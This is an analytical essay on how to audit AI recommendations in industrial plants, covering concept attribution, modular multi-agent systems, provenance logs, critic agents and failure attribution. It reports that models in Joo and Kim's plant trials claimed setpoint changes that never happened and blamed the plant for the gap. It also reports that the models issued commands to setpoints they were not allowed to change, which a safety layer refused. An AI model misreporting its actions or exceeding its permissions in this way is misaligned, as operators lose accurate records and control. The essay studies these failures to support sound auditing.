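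The tracing of concepts relies on an extra layer just before the output. An automated pipeline first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and training then tied parts of this layer to the labels. Other parts hold concepts without labels, and a residual holds the rest. The final step is a plain sum, so the score of each possible next word $y$ divides exactly:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y).$$

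Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ that of the residual. For the compressor, the scores might look like this:

| Contribution | "open" | "wait" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor surge | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Overdue maintenance | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Half of the difference between the scores for "open" and "wait" comes from overdue maintenance. A display that ranks concepts by their contribution to "open" alone would put surge first, even though surge adds almost as much to "wait". An engineer should therefore ask how much each concept contributes to the difference between the two scores.

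The sum is exact by construction, unlike sums of features that researchers extract from an ordinary network after training. Guide Labs names two ways it can still mislead. The residual may account for most of the prediction, so that the named concepts explain little, or a concept may carry more information than its label describes, as when a variable called "sports" also encodes gender. Training penalizes both problems. Guide Labs reports that the concepts account for more of the prediction as models get larger, and that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

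In the last step of *Steerling-8B*, changing a concept's value changes the scores by the stated amount. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects that training a model's activations to match labels could make it look interpretable without the named concepts driving its decisions. This is too strong for the last step, but it could be true of the earlier layers, which produce the concept values and are an ordinary transformer. They could arrive at "open" because of a remembered shutdown and then activate whichever concepts lead to that word. An engineer could test a concept labeled "small surge margin" by describing a compressor that turns slowly, so that its flow is low but its surge margin is comfortable. If the concept is still active, it is probably tracking low flow.

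Guide Labs replaces an input word with a mask and measures how much a score changes. This directly measures how much the score depends on that word. Because the model was trained to fill in masked words, the method avoids the unrealistic inputs that SHAP can create.

The link to training data is much weaker. The model compares its internal representation of the output with stored representations of training text and lists the closest matches. The technical report calls this "Similarity not causation" and explicitly does not claim that the matched text influenced the output. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026) describes tracing an output to the training documents that shaped it, but the method cannot establish which documents did so. Three revisions of the same manual would have nearly identical representations, and all of them could appear on the list even if only the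 oldest had affected the advice. A listed document may also not support the advice, because a page that forbids opening the valve can be very similar to one that requires it.

Outsiders can check only part of this. The weights are public, and Morishige's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the model on a local machine. According to Guide Labs, the released package includes notebooks for attributing outputs to concepts and inputs, but doesn't directly support attribution to training data. That feature is part of Clarity, a platform Guide Labs opened by invitation in June 2026 as a research preview. The figures on how well the attributions work come from the company itself. Clarity users could check whether the listed documents agree with an answer, but finding out whether the documents influenced it would require retraining the model without them.

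## Systems built from separate models, databases and calculators

In the modular version of the compressor assistant, a language model called the orchestrator combines the results of the margin calculator, the shutdown statistics and the manual search, which are all separate from it. An engineer who doubts the advice can read the log of those results instead of retraining a network or searching its activations.

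The argument that this makes auditing easier has four premises.

1. Each part draws on one source.
2. The system records every result that one part passes to another.
3. The advice depends only on those results.
4. An auditor can inspect the rule that combines them.

If all of these are true, tracing advice takes only reading and arithmetic. Suppose a rule in ordinary code says to open the recycle valve if the margin is below the manual's minimum, or if more than half of the similar cases in the archive ended in a shutdown. The log shows a margin of 8 percent from the physics model, a minimum of 10 percent and seven shutdowns in eleven cases. An auditor can run the rule with each of the three sources included or left out, eight combinations in all, in less than a second. The archive alone is enough to produce the advice, and so are the physics model and the manual together. Correcting only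 the manual would therefore not change the advice. To learn the same thing about a single trained network, the auditor would have to retrain it or estimate the effect of retraining.

### Who makes the argument

In July 2026, Li, Yuan and Wang of the Chinese turbine manufacturer Mingyang Smart Energy proposed a federated architecture for wind turbines in *Industrial Tokenization for LLM-Based Health Intelligence*. A separate program analyses each kind of data and turns its result into an Industrial Token, a short text in a standard form that gives the result, its source, the period it covers, the operating conditions and the level of confidence. A central language model then uses the tokens to assess the turbine's condition.

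Li and colleagues argue that putting all the data into a single model may make its conclusions harder to trace. They neither measure traceability nor compare their design with such a model. Much of their argument is about maintenance. Turbines differ in their sensors, controllers and suppliers, and replacing one program is easier than redeveloping a model that covers everything.

So far they have built the path for only one source, vibration. One of their tokens describes a main bearing that showed signs of a fault on 22 of 30 valid days. Another describes a gearbox whose vibration signal was distorted on all 31 days, so the token marks the absence of a fault warning as unreliable. This format is useful because the language model receives the doubt about the sensor together with the result.

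Li and colleagues pasted the two tokens into ChatGPT and asked it to interpret them. But the bearing's token already contained the verdict "critical" and a recommendation to inspect the turbine, so ChatGPT could have given the right advice by copying it. The demonstration also used only one source, so it could not show how a language model weighs vibration against maintenance records, which is when it becomes hard to tell where the advice came from.

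In their September 2026 position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild argue more broadly that organisations should use many models, each trained on one part of their numerical records, and use language models only to translate questions and explain results (section "Composition, not monolith"). They say auditors would then have lineage, a map that a program can compute from every output back to the records behind it. Attribution methods only estimate which inputs mattered. All three disclose that they are affiliated with Duo Dimensio, which develops such systems.

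The distinction is sound for a calculator. If the margin is $(5400-5000)/5000$, the formula shows exactly how each recorded number contributed. But when a language model combines the results, lineage lists only what the model received. Vandeventer and colleagues accept a version of this point, arguing that when a language model writes code and a tool runs it, the lineage is no more reliable than the step in which the model wrote the code.

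Researchers without a product to sell also support modular design. *Trust by design* (2026) presents modularity as a key to trustworthy systems and illustrates this with a model of a company's refund department, but does not measure whether people find the result easier to trust or check. According to Chiatti and colleagues, mature software products consist of many parts because this gives engineers control and flexibility and makes maintenance cheaper. The popularity of modular systems is therefore weak evidence that they are easy to audit.

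### MAKA, an assistant for machining rotor blades

*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, May 2026) describes a more complete example, MAKA, which recommends corrections for a machine tool that cuts titanium rotor blades. MAKA uses all three kinds of source and keeps them separate. The physics comes from two simulators, one for how the blade bends under the cutting tool and one for how far the tool strays from its programmed path. The historical data consists of 3D scans of 16 finished blades. The documents are four research papers on machining titanium.

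Four agents, which are roles that a language model plays with different instructions and tools, share the work.

- The Central agent interprets the user's question and decides which agent should handle it.
- The Analysis agent calls programs that always return the same output for the same input. It has to supply a provenance map, which links every number in its answer to the output of a particular program.
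- The Knowledge Graph agent looks up rules and facts in a database and has to cite the entries it uses.
- The Critic agent checks whether the answer addresses the question, whether every number has a program output behind it, whether every rule cites an entry, and whether the proposed correction is physically plausible and within safety limits.

The Critic can accept an answer, send it back for revision or pass it to a person. After a fixed number of failed revisions, it must pass the answer to a person. A person also reviews every accepted recommendation before anyone changes the machine's settings.

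This design implements the four premises more fully than most, which makes it a good test of them.

### Parts that mix their sources

Hoang and colleagues built MAKA's document database by having gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, process the four papers in short overlapping pieces and record their claims as triples, such as a cutting speed, the relation "increases" and tool wear. Any of the 2,701 triples could contain a misreading, or something the model picked up in training rather than from the papers. The database stores some surrounding text with each triple, so an engineer can compare the two, but a citation that points only to the triple could lead to a claim the paper never made.

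The historical figures also depend on the simulator. To find out how the blades changed over the production run, MAKA subtracts the simulated path error from the scans and analyses the remainder, so any error in the simulator also changes the figures that seem to come from the scans. Similarly, if engineers have calibrated a compressor simulator on the archive, errors in the archive affect the figures that seem to come from physics.

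Separate parts don't prevent this mixing, but developers can record it. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) does so for an air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. A database describes the plant in 162 entries, including its measuring points, 16 quantities calculated from them and 34 assumptions. Each calculated quantity is linked to its inputs and assumptions. For example, four rely on an assumed atmospheric pressure of 1013 hectopascals, and six rely on the assumption that two flow sensors are accurate. If the measured pressure turns out to be different, the database shows which results to recalculate.

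No method for examining a trained network provides such a list. But none of the tasks in Joo and Kim's experiments required a calculated quantity, so they have not yet shown that this part of the database improves an assistant's advice.

### What a provenance graph records

Developers can log how results pass between programs using W3C PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. It describes a process as a graph with three kinds of node. Entities are pieces of data, activities are the steps that use or produce them, and agents are the people or programs responsible. In the compressor's graph, the flow reading and the surge limit are entities. The margin calculation is an activity that uses them to produce another entity, the result of 8 percent. The orchestrator then uses that result in another activity, writing its advice. An auditor starts at the advice and follows the links backwards.

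The standard predates assistants based on language models and has no specific terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. The system records each prompt and response, the model's name, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. It links these records to the simulations and measurements in the same graph.

Souza and colleagues tried their graph on an imitation of a metal-printing process that Oak Ridge National Laboratory is developing. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physical model predicts the effect of several possible settings, and a language model chooses the settings for the next layer. They used the graph to answer five kinds of question, such as which prompt preceded a surprising decision and which later decisions a faulty one could have affected. They call the evaluation preliminary. It shows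 that the graph can return the requested records, but they didn't test whether using it helped people find the cause of an error more often or more quickly.

In the printing process, each decision is an input to the next, so a trace back from layer 1,000 returns the measurements and decisions of all 999 earlier layers. The trace is complete, but it doesn't show which of these records mattered. The graph can also return the reasoning behind a decision, but the language model wrote this text, and experiments with misleading hints have shown that such text can leave out what influenced the answer.

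A part may even run without affecting the output. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) examined 25 named modules in a system built around a language model. Eighteen of them calculated values that never reached the system's output. Some of the other seven supplied only decorative text or unused metadata, and none of the seven affected which steps the system took. This was a single system, and other developers may be more careful, but an auditor should not assume that a part contributes to the advice just because it appears in a diagram. Most of these faults were visible in the code, which is an advantage of separate parts, since nobody can read a single network's weights in this way.

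### What the orchestrator adds from memory

The main objection to the argument is that the orchestrator is itself a single trained network, so its recommendations are hard to trace for the same reasons. It can recommend opening the valve because of something it learned in pretraining, even if the log contains a calculated margin, a page from a document and a list of past shutdowns that would all justify the same advice.

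MAKA's tests show that language models can answer some questions from knowledge learned in training. Hoang and colleagues asked six models questions about machining titanium, with and without the database. The average score on questions with numerical answers rose from 0.35 to 0.47 with the database. Two of the models improved by less than 0.02, and Hoang and colleagues suggest that their weights already contained strong knowledge of the subject. In a working system, such a model could give much the same answer whether or not it used the entries it cites.

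A modular system can guard against invented figures by rejecting any number or rule without a recorded origin, as MAKA's Critic has to do. If the orchestrator advises keeping a margin of 12 percent, and no calculator or document returned 12, the answer goes back for revision. An ordinary program can do much of this check by comparing the numbers in the answer with those in the log. However, remembered knowledge can still influence the advice in ways that the check doesn't detect.

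One of these is selection. For example, the search tool might return the 10 percent rule together with a note that short dips below it are harmless during a change of speed. The orchestrator, which learned from reports of wrecked compressors in training, cites the rule and leaves out the note. Every number in its answer can be traced to a source, but the decision to ignore the note came from its training. The orchestrator can also skip searching the archive. And if it learned the 10 percent figure in training and the manual contains the same figure, the check can't show which one it used, just as an accurate citation need not be faithful to how the answer was produced.

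Such a system can also draw conclusions in words. In one of Hoang and colleagues' examples, a user gives MAKA a picture of simulation results and asks for the settings with the smallest deviation. MAKA picks the correct settings, but its answer also describes them as giving "the most stable simulation outcome". The picture shows how far the blade bends, not whether the cutting process is stable. The same answer includes a warning that high speeds may cause more chatter, a harmful vibration of the tool. The printed answer gives no database entry for this warning or the five others beside it.

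A critic that can judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence might catch such statements. This takes more than matching numbers, so developers tend to use another language model as the critic. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that AI systems that share components, such as a foundation model, can also share failures. If the orchestrator and the critic have both learned that 10 percent is the usual margin, both may miss that the plant's new wheel requires 12.

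Hoang and colleagues tested whether the Critic could repair a bad choice of tools. They ran 75 questions on each of six models, with and without the Critic, and in most cases deleted some of the hints about which tools the question required. They scored the choice of tools by F1, which is 1 if the system calls every required tool and no others. The Critic raised the average from 0.29 to 0.67. In 61 percent of the cases where the Critic had missing hints to replace, the system ended up calling all the tools it needed. However, they did not insert numbers without an origin to see how many the Critic would let through.

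Another test compared MAKA with a single language model that had access to the same tools. Both did well on questions that required one tool, but MAKA did much better on questions that required several tools in the right order, with a reported advantage of up to 87.5 percentage points. With 25 questions at each level of difficulty, scores from one complete run can differ only in multiples of 4 points, so the 87.5 figure must have been calculated some other way. The comparison shows that dividing the work among agents helps language models use tools. It doesn't show that MAKA is easier to audit than a network trained on simulations, scans and papers together, because it included neither such a network nor an auditor.

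Developers could avoid the orchestrator's influence by taking the decision away from it. Vandeventer and colleagues describe a computer security system that Wild helped to develop. A separately trained policy chooses one of five ways to investigate a suspicious computer, and a language model only writes the explanation. In tests on recorded attacks, 91 percent of the system's alarms were correct, and it found 87 percent of the attacks. But the policy is a trained network too, and Vandeventer and colleagues acknowledge that tracing its decisions back to the original records involves a learned component. Somebody who asks why the policy made a decision therefore still has to examine a set of weights. Only an explicit rule like the one for the recycle valve removes this problem, and engineers can't write such a rule for every situation.

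If the orchestrator has to make the decision, an auditor can test its dependence on the log directly. The parts pass their results as readable text, so the auditor can change the margin from 8 percent to 15, remove the shutdowns and rerun only the last step. If the advice to open the valve doesn't change, neither of those results was necessary for it. To run the same test on a single network, the auditor would first have to find the margin among its activations, and it may not be there in an editable form.

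### An assistant in a working plant

Joo and Kim's tests on an air-handling plant give evidence of how language models behave when they can choose whether to consult a traceable source. They built nine tasks from the plant's records, such as finding out why a drying unit had stopped twice without an order. The unit's own automatic control had caused the stops, although a fault was the obvious explanation. Four open language models received the same descriptions of the plant in different forms. In one version, the prompt included the descriptions as about 45,000 characters of text. In another, the models had to look them up with three query tools, each of which named the database entry it returned.

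The query tools leave a better record than a long prompt because an engineer can see which entries the model received and compare its statements with them. A statement based on a long prompt has no link to a particular passage. But the models scored 0.777 on average with the text in the prompt and only 0.638 with the tools.

| Model | Knowledge in the prompt | Query tools | Trials in which it used the tools |
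|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.737 | 0.407 | 23 of 27 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 0.765 | 0.737 | 24 of 27 |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 0.712 | 0.486 | 2 of 27 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 27 of 27 |

Two of the models did badly for different reasons, which the averages don't show. EXAONE almost never called the tools, so it answered without most of the available knowledge. Qwen called them in most trials but gave no answer in 13 of 27. GLM-5.2, by far the largest of the four models with about 750 billion weights, did about equally well with both versions. Traceability therefore reduced performance greatly for two models and little or not at all for the others. Joo and Kim added the query tools after registering their main hypotheses, and the tools also gave access to calculated quantities that the text lacked, so the comparison is only exploratory.

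The models also searched the plant's operating journal in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, although it contained accounts of the incidents they had to diagnose. When Joo and Kim put the relevant journal entry into the prompt, the models used it. A log would show that the journal was available but not searched, but an operator who knows only that the assistant is connected to the journal could easily assume that its diagnosis takes past incidents into account.

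Joo and Kim then let the models control the real plant. In 14 runs, a model had to raise the air's temperature or humidity by changing one setpoint, the value a controller tries to maintain. Every command passed through a safety layer, an ordinary program that checked it against fixed limits, carried it out or refused it, and recorded the result. The air reached the target range in 12 of the runs. The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands, mostly because they named a setpoint the model was not allowed to change.

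The models' reports were much less reliable than their control of the plant. In the runs with GLM-5.2, between 24 and 68 percent of the factual claims had no support in the evidence from the same turn. For gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model that read the plant's data in every turn, the figure was 4 to 19 percent. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, for example because they relied on an earlier reading. gpt-5.6-sol was also the main judge, which could have favoured it, although a second judge ranked the runs almost identically.

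In at least four of the 14 runs, the model reported setpoint changes that had never happened. In one run, it issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. When the data showed that the setpoint had not moved, the model attributed this to a fault in the plant.

This is good evidence for rejecting numbers without a recorded origin, since a program that checked the four values against the log would have found no source reading for any of them. It also shows why an orchestrator should not write its own audit log. Joo and Kim knew what had happened because the safety layer kept a separate record. If they had saved only the model's messages, the record would have included changes that never happened.

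### A formula for dividing the error

Even when the combining rule is open to inspection, its results can mislead. MAKA splits the error of a blade into parts by a published formula. At each measured position, $s_n$ is the deviation of blade $n$ from the design, and $p$ is the path error that the simulator predicts. MAKA subtracts one from the other and fits a straight line to the remainder over the 16 blades:

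$$s_n - p = c + b\,(n-1) + \epsilon_n .$$

The constant $c$ is the residual, which includes the bending of the blade. The slope $b$ is the change from one blade to the next, which Hoang and colleagues use as a sign of tool wear, and $\epsilon_n$ is the scatter around the line. For a given blade, the drift is $d = b\,(n-1)$, so the predicted deviation is $p + c + d$. MAKA also reports what fraction of the error each part represents. For the path error, this is

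$$\frac{|p|}{|p| + |c| + |d|},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If the path error is +6 thousandths of an inch, the residual is −5 and the drift is +1, the blade deviates by 2 thousandths.

| Part | Value | Reported fraction | Deviation if engineers eliminate this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path error $p$ | +6 | 50% | −4 |
| Residual $c$ | −5 | 42% | +7 |
| Drift $d$ | +1 | 8% | +1 |

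The percentages show the size of each part but not its direction, so an engineer who sees only them would start with the path error. Eliminating it would double the size of the deviation, because the residual had been cancelling most of the path error. Eliminating the drift, which has the smallest percentage, would halve the deviation. MAKA also calculates the values with their signs, which an engineer can use to avoid this mistake.

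The values are also uncertain. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that $c$ is "not uniquely identifiable as deflection alone", because it contains every constant error that the path simulation leaves out, including errors in the simulation itself. If the simulator predicts a path error of 6 when the true figure is 1, the measurements imply a residual of −5 even if the blade does not bend. The correct fractions would then be 50 percent path error, no residual and 50 percent drift. The scans alone are not enough to tell these two explanations apart, much as measurements alone can't determine the split between an equation and a learned correction in a hybrid model.

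Both problems are easy to find because the formula is published and short. An auditor can work through it by hand, try other values and ask for a separate measurement of the path error. If a single network printed the same percentages, the auditor would have no formula to check them against.

The formula does not determine which part of the error to correct or by how much. In MAKA, the agents propose this and a person approves it. The proposed corrections reduced the predicted deviation over most of the blade from around a hundredth of an inch to about a thousandth. Hoang and colleagues tested the corrections only in simulation, so they have not yet shown that the chosen causes were the real ones.

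### Finding the part that failed

When a modular system gives bad advice, its log should help an auditor find the part responsible. Researchers have tested how well this works, mostly with teams of language-model agents that search the web or write code. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) presents the first collection of such cases, with 184 failures from 127 systems. Each failure is labeled with the agent at fault and the decisive step. The logs include each agent's output but not all of its input.

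*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete logs and tested whether language models could find the causes. Given the complete log and the correct answer to the original task, the models identified the agent responsible in 65.9 percent of cases and the step responsible in 30.3 percent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. Failures are therefore substantially easier to trace when the log records what each part received as well as what it returned.

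An auditor in a plant often doesn't yet know what the correct advice would have been. When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct answer, the models found the right agent in 59.1 percent of cases and the right step in 26.1 percent. Letting the models rerun parts of the system with changed inputs helped only slightly.

Later work has improved the methods but not closed the gap between the two figures. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it tested was still markedly less accurate at identifying the faulty step than the faulty agent. This is partly because an agent usually acts several times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. Engineers often need to know the step, because knowing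 that the orchestrator was at fault doesn't help much if it made thirty decisions.

Human experts don't always agree either. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who marked the faulty steps in 289 logs differed in up to about 60 percent of cases. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task, such as whether they should have searched the web before writing code. The paper argues that language models look worse than they are when a test accepts only one answer. That is probably right, but the experts' disagreement also means that two engineers with the same complete log could decide to repair different parts.

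Chen and colleagues use a convention that can settle some of these cases. They assign the fault to the step at which failure became inevitable. Suppose the compressor's search tool returns an outdated page, and a critic whose task includes checking revision dates accepts it. The critic is at fault under their rule because it missed the last chance to correct the mistake. The plant should repair the critic, but it should also remove the old page so that it doesn't have to rely on the critic to catch the same mistake again.

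These results are more discouraging for the orchestrator and the critic than for the rest of a modular system, because the tests mainly concern decisions that language models made in ordinary text. A surge calculator always returns the same margin for the same flow and speed, so an engineer can repeat the calculation and compare it with a measurement. MAKA requires all numbers to come from such programs, so engineers can check a large part of its work without judging any reasoning. General methods for auditing complete systems are less developed. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, found a growing but fragmented literature and no sign that its methods had matured as it grew.

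None of these studies compared a modular system with a single network trained on the same sources. A direct test would put the same errors into both, such as an outdated margin in the manual and a winter of false shutdowns in the archive, and measure how often and how quickly engineers found them. The false shutdowns should be clearly easier to find in the modular system, because they remain in a table that anyone can open. But if the outdated margin is also in the orchestrator's weights, engineers could correct the manual, see the new figure in every log and still receive advice based on the old one.

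## What an audit of an industrial recommendation requires

Suppose the assistant advises the operator to leave the recycle valve closed. The operator agrees, the flow dips twenty minutes later, and the compressor surges and damages a bearing. The plant then orders an audit to reconstruct what happened, judge whether the advice was justified, assign responsibility, and correct the cause. These tasks depend on different meanings of "came from", so the same assistant can be easy to audit for one task and very hard for another.

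### The evidence each task needs

| Task | Evidence it needs | Evidence it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct what happened | Recorded provenance | Training influence, mechanism |
| Judge the advice | Support from evidence that applies to the machine as it is now | Proof that the network used this evidence |
| Assign responsibility | Recorded provenance, including people's decisions, and often input dependence or training influence | Mechanism |
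| Correct the cause | Input dependence or training influence | Support |

Reconstructing what happened is fairly easy even for a single network, because there is little to record. The log has to contain the readings and documents that the network received, the version of its weights, its advice, the operator's response and the command that reached the valve. The record of that command should come from the control system, since Joo and Kim's language models reported setpoint changes that had never happened.

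An auditor can judge the advice by comparing it with the physics of the compressor and the current manual, without examining the network. Advice can be justified even if the network gave it for a bad reason, such as the word "WARNING" at the top of a lubrication page. This comparison is enough to decide whether to open the valve today, but deciding whether to rely on the assistant next month also requires either evidence about its mechanism or a long record of tests.

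To assign responsibility, the auditor must know what people did as well as what the software did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for this, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The compressor's log may record that the operator clicked "accept", but not whether the operator had the time or authority to refuse.

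Responsibility for an accident can also depend on what caused the advice. Suppose an outdated rule was in both the plant's document database and the vendor's training data, and either copy was enough to produce the advice that led to the accident. The plant and the vendor can then each truthfully say that the accident would have happened without their copy. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each copy a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but whether the plant should have told the vendor about a change to the machine depends on their contract.

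Checking whether evidence supports a recommendation doesn't help an engineer correct the cause of a wrong one. The engineer may be able to prove the advice wrong using the current manual, but still won't know which source to correct.

### Why a complete record is not a justification

Three years before the accident, the plant fitted a new wheel to the compressor. At the present speed the old wheel surged at 5,000 cubic metres per hour, and the new one surges at 5,300. The manufacturer also raised the required margin from 10 to 12 percent, but nobody replaced the manual in the database or the limit in the calculator. At a flow of 5,600, the log reads:

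- surge limit 5,000, from the manufacturer's test report;
- margin $(5600-5000)/5000 = 12\%$, from the calculator;
- required margin 10 percent, from the manual, with page and revision number;
- advice: leave the valve closed.

Every entry correctly records where its number came from, and the advice follows from the numbers. But the actual margin is

$$\frac{5600-5300}{5300} \approx 6\%,$$

half of what the new wheel requires. The record is complete, and the advice is still wrong because its evidence describes a machine that no longer exists.

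Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in general terms in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*. They argue that a provenance record doesn't show that pieces of evidence are independent, and that being able to replay a calculation doesn't show that its result applies to the present configuration. Their main example is a cold plate, which cools a battery with liquid flowing through channels. An agent increases the number of channels from eight to twelve and runs a flow simulation. If the simulation still uses the eight-channel mesh (the grid of points on which it calculates), it can finish normally and produce a tidy report about the old design.

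An auditor who counts sources needs to check whether they are independent. In the compressor's log, the surge limit and the required margin both come from the manufacturer's tests of the old wheel, so they agree whichever wheel is installed. Two independent sources that each had a 10 percent chance of being wrong would both be wrong only 1 percent of the time, but if both relied on the same outdated test, the chance would still be 10 percent. A provenance graph can reveal the shared origin, but Wang and colleagues point out that somebody still has to work out whether an error there would affect the conclusion.

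They also found false entries in their own prototypes, which shows that an entry can be traceable and still wrong. In one case, an adapter, a program that connects the agent to engineering software, reported a match although the system already held a fact that contradicted it. In another, an audit misread a parameter in the same way as the part it was auditing.

If the database had recorded which wheel each document covers, and the plant had recorded which wheel was installed, a simple program could have prevented the compressor accident by rejecting the manual before the assistant used it. A single trained network that has learned the 10 percent rule has no field recording which wheel the rule covers, so a program can't run the same check on it.

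### Judging the action instead of its origin

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, proposes judging industrial advice by whether the recommended action is admissible, regardless of what in the model produced it. It argues that a correct diagnosis is not enough, since a model can recognise a cooling failure in a reactor and still recommend an action that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow meter or comes too late.

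The assistant's answer goes into an action record, which lists the proposed action, the diagnosis, the cited evidence, the checks already made, the assistant's authority, its confidence and a way to reverse the action. A program compares the record with a profile of the plant, a set of files that describe its equipment, hazards and procedures. The record has to pass five gates:

- T0 checks that the record is complete and that the program can match it to the profile.
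- T1 checks that the evidence is available, up to date and consistent with the state of the plant.
- T2 checks that the record addresses the relevant hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else.
- T3 checks authority, procedure and whether the plant can recover from the action.
- T4 checks the physical consequences, by simulation or by rules, over a period that the profile fixes in advance.

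No language model is the main judge at these gates, so the same record, profile and software version always give the same verdict. The verdict depends on how much authority the plant has granted. An advisory-only assistant may explain and recommend checks, but it fails T3 if it directly instructs someone to move a valve, even when moving the valve would be right. Advice to verify, hold or escalate can pass, so a model isn't penalized for reporting that its evidence is poor.

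Only records that pass every gate receive a score:

$$A = 0.15\,s_1 + 0.15\,s_2 + 0.20\,s_3 + 0.30\,s_4 + 0.20\,s_5 .$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_4$ measure how well the record did at gates T1 to T4, and $s_5$ measures how useful the action is compared with other admissible ones. Advice that exceeds the assistant's authority gets no score because of the gates. Without them, such advice would score 0.80 if it were otherwise perfect, more than much of the admissible advice. Misra and colleagues say the weights are specific to this release and recommend publishing the result of every check beside the total.

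This method tests a recommendation's support and consequences, and it works equally well for a single network and a modular system. It can't detect an unfaithful citation, because the program has access only to the record. The verdict also depends on the accuracy of the profile. If engineers had written the compressor's profile from the old manual and the old surge limit, the fatal advice could have passed every gate.

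Misra and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect profile gives misleading verdicts. They have published profiles for a chemical reactor and a distillation column, both written within their own project, and mention compressor surge protection as a possible addition. They have not yet reported results for any language model, so ADMITBench has not shown how often models that diagnose a fault correctly then recommend something inadmissible.

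### The case for testing instead of tracing

Engineers have long relied on formulas they can't trace to their sources. The formulas for heat transfer in a pipe, for example, contain constants fitted to old measurements, but engineers judge a formula by whether it has worked for the same kind of pipe and range of flows. Wang and colleagues cite a NASA standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B, among the approaches that emphasise a model's intended use, the evidence for it and the conditions in which it applies. By that standard, a single network that has passed demanding tests for its intended use may deserve more trust than a modular system that is easy to trace but often wrong.

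Suppose the single network gives wrong advice once in 1,000 recommendations and the modular system once in 100. Over 10,000 recommendations, the network makes 10 errors and the modular system 100. To match the unreviewed network, reviewers would have to use the log to catch 90 of the modular system's 100 errors before anyone acted on them. Traceability can also reduce performance, as it did for two of the four models in Joo and Kim's tests.

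Some practitioners agree. Siemens interviewed 36 people, 21 of them its own staff, for *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023). Some suggested certifying AI by black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, and one felt that certifying a unit did not require understanding the AI. Many others saw value in explanations. Interviewees also warned that authorities generally don't accept statistical measures such as accuracy as proof of safety. Some companies had stopped planned product launches for this reason. Only two of the 36 were certification engineers, so the interviews can't show which opinion is most common among certifiers.

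The main reply concerns rare conditions. If a network has an error rate $q$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a mistake is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so 3,000 tests without a mistake are good evidence that the error rate is below 0.1 percent. But this is the average rate over conditions like those in the tests. If a particular combination of light gas and falling speed occurs in one hour out of 10,000, a random selection of 3,000 hours has a 74 percent chance of missing it completely. The network could fail every time in that condition and still pass. The same formula shows how little small tests prove. Wang and colleagues report 0 hazardous commits in 29 cases and warn that this is not a probability of safety. Even if the 29 cases had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with an error rate of 10 percent.

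Engineers don't have to choose test conditions at random. They can use a simulator to produce a thousand cases of light gas and falling speed in an afternoon. This works if the simulator is independent of the network's training. If the developer trained the network on the same simulator, and the simulator describes light gas wrongly, the network will pass by repeating the simulator's error. An audit therefore needs the provenance of the test cases too, at least to show that they don't share a mistake with the training data. An operator who can't see the vendor's data should prefer test cases the vendor could not have used, such as new measurements from the plant.

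Tracing a recommendation to its sources has no automatic advantage in rare conditions either. A log that correctly cites seven shutdowns with the usual gas provides little evidence about a shutdown with a lighter gas. A formula that includes the effect of the gas gives much better grounds for advice about the lighter gas, and so would evidence that a single network computes the same relation outside its training range. Knowing the mechanism and having checked it helps in both cases, and a modular system makes this easier only where a part uses an explicit formula.

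The argument from testing is weakest after a change to the plant. Tests with the old wheel don't show that the network gives good advice for the new one. In a modular system, engineers can replace the surge limit in the calculator and retest the recommendations that depend on it. Wang and colleagues' framework includes this kind of selective recheck, using recorded dependencies to find the results that the changed part affects. Retraining a single network can alter any of its answers, so the plant would have to repeat all the tests.

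Well-validated networks are still mostly hypothetical. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents and found that 75 percent of the systems were at the prototype and early validation stage. Only 9.1 percent came with deployment-oriented evidence. Many of these agents use separate tools, so the lack of evidence from working plants also weakens the case for modular systems.

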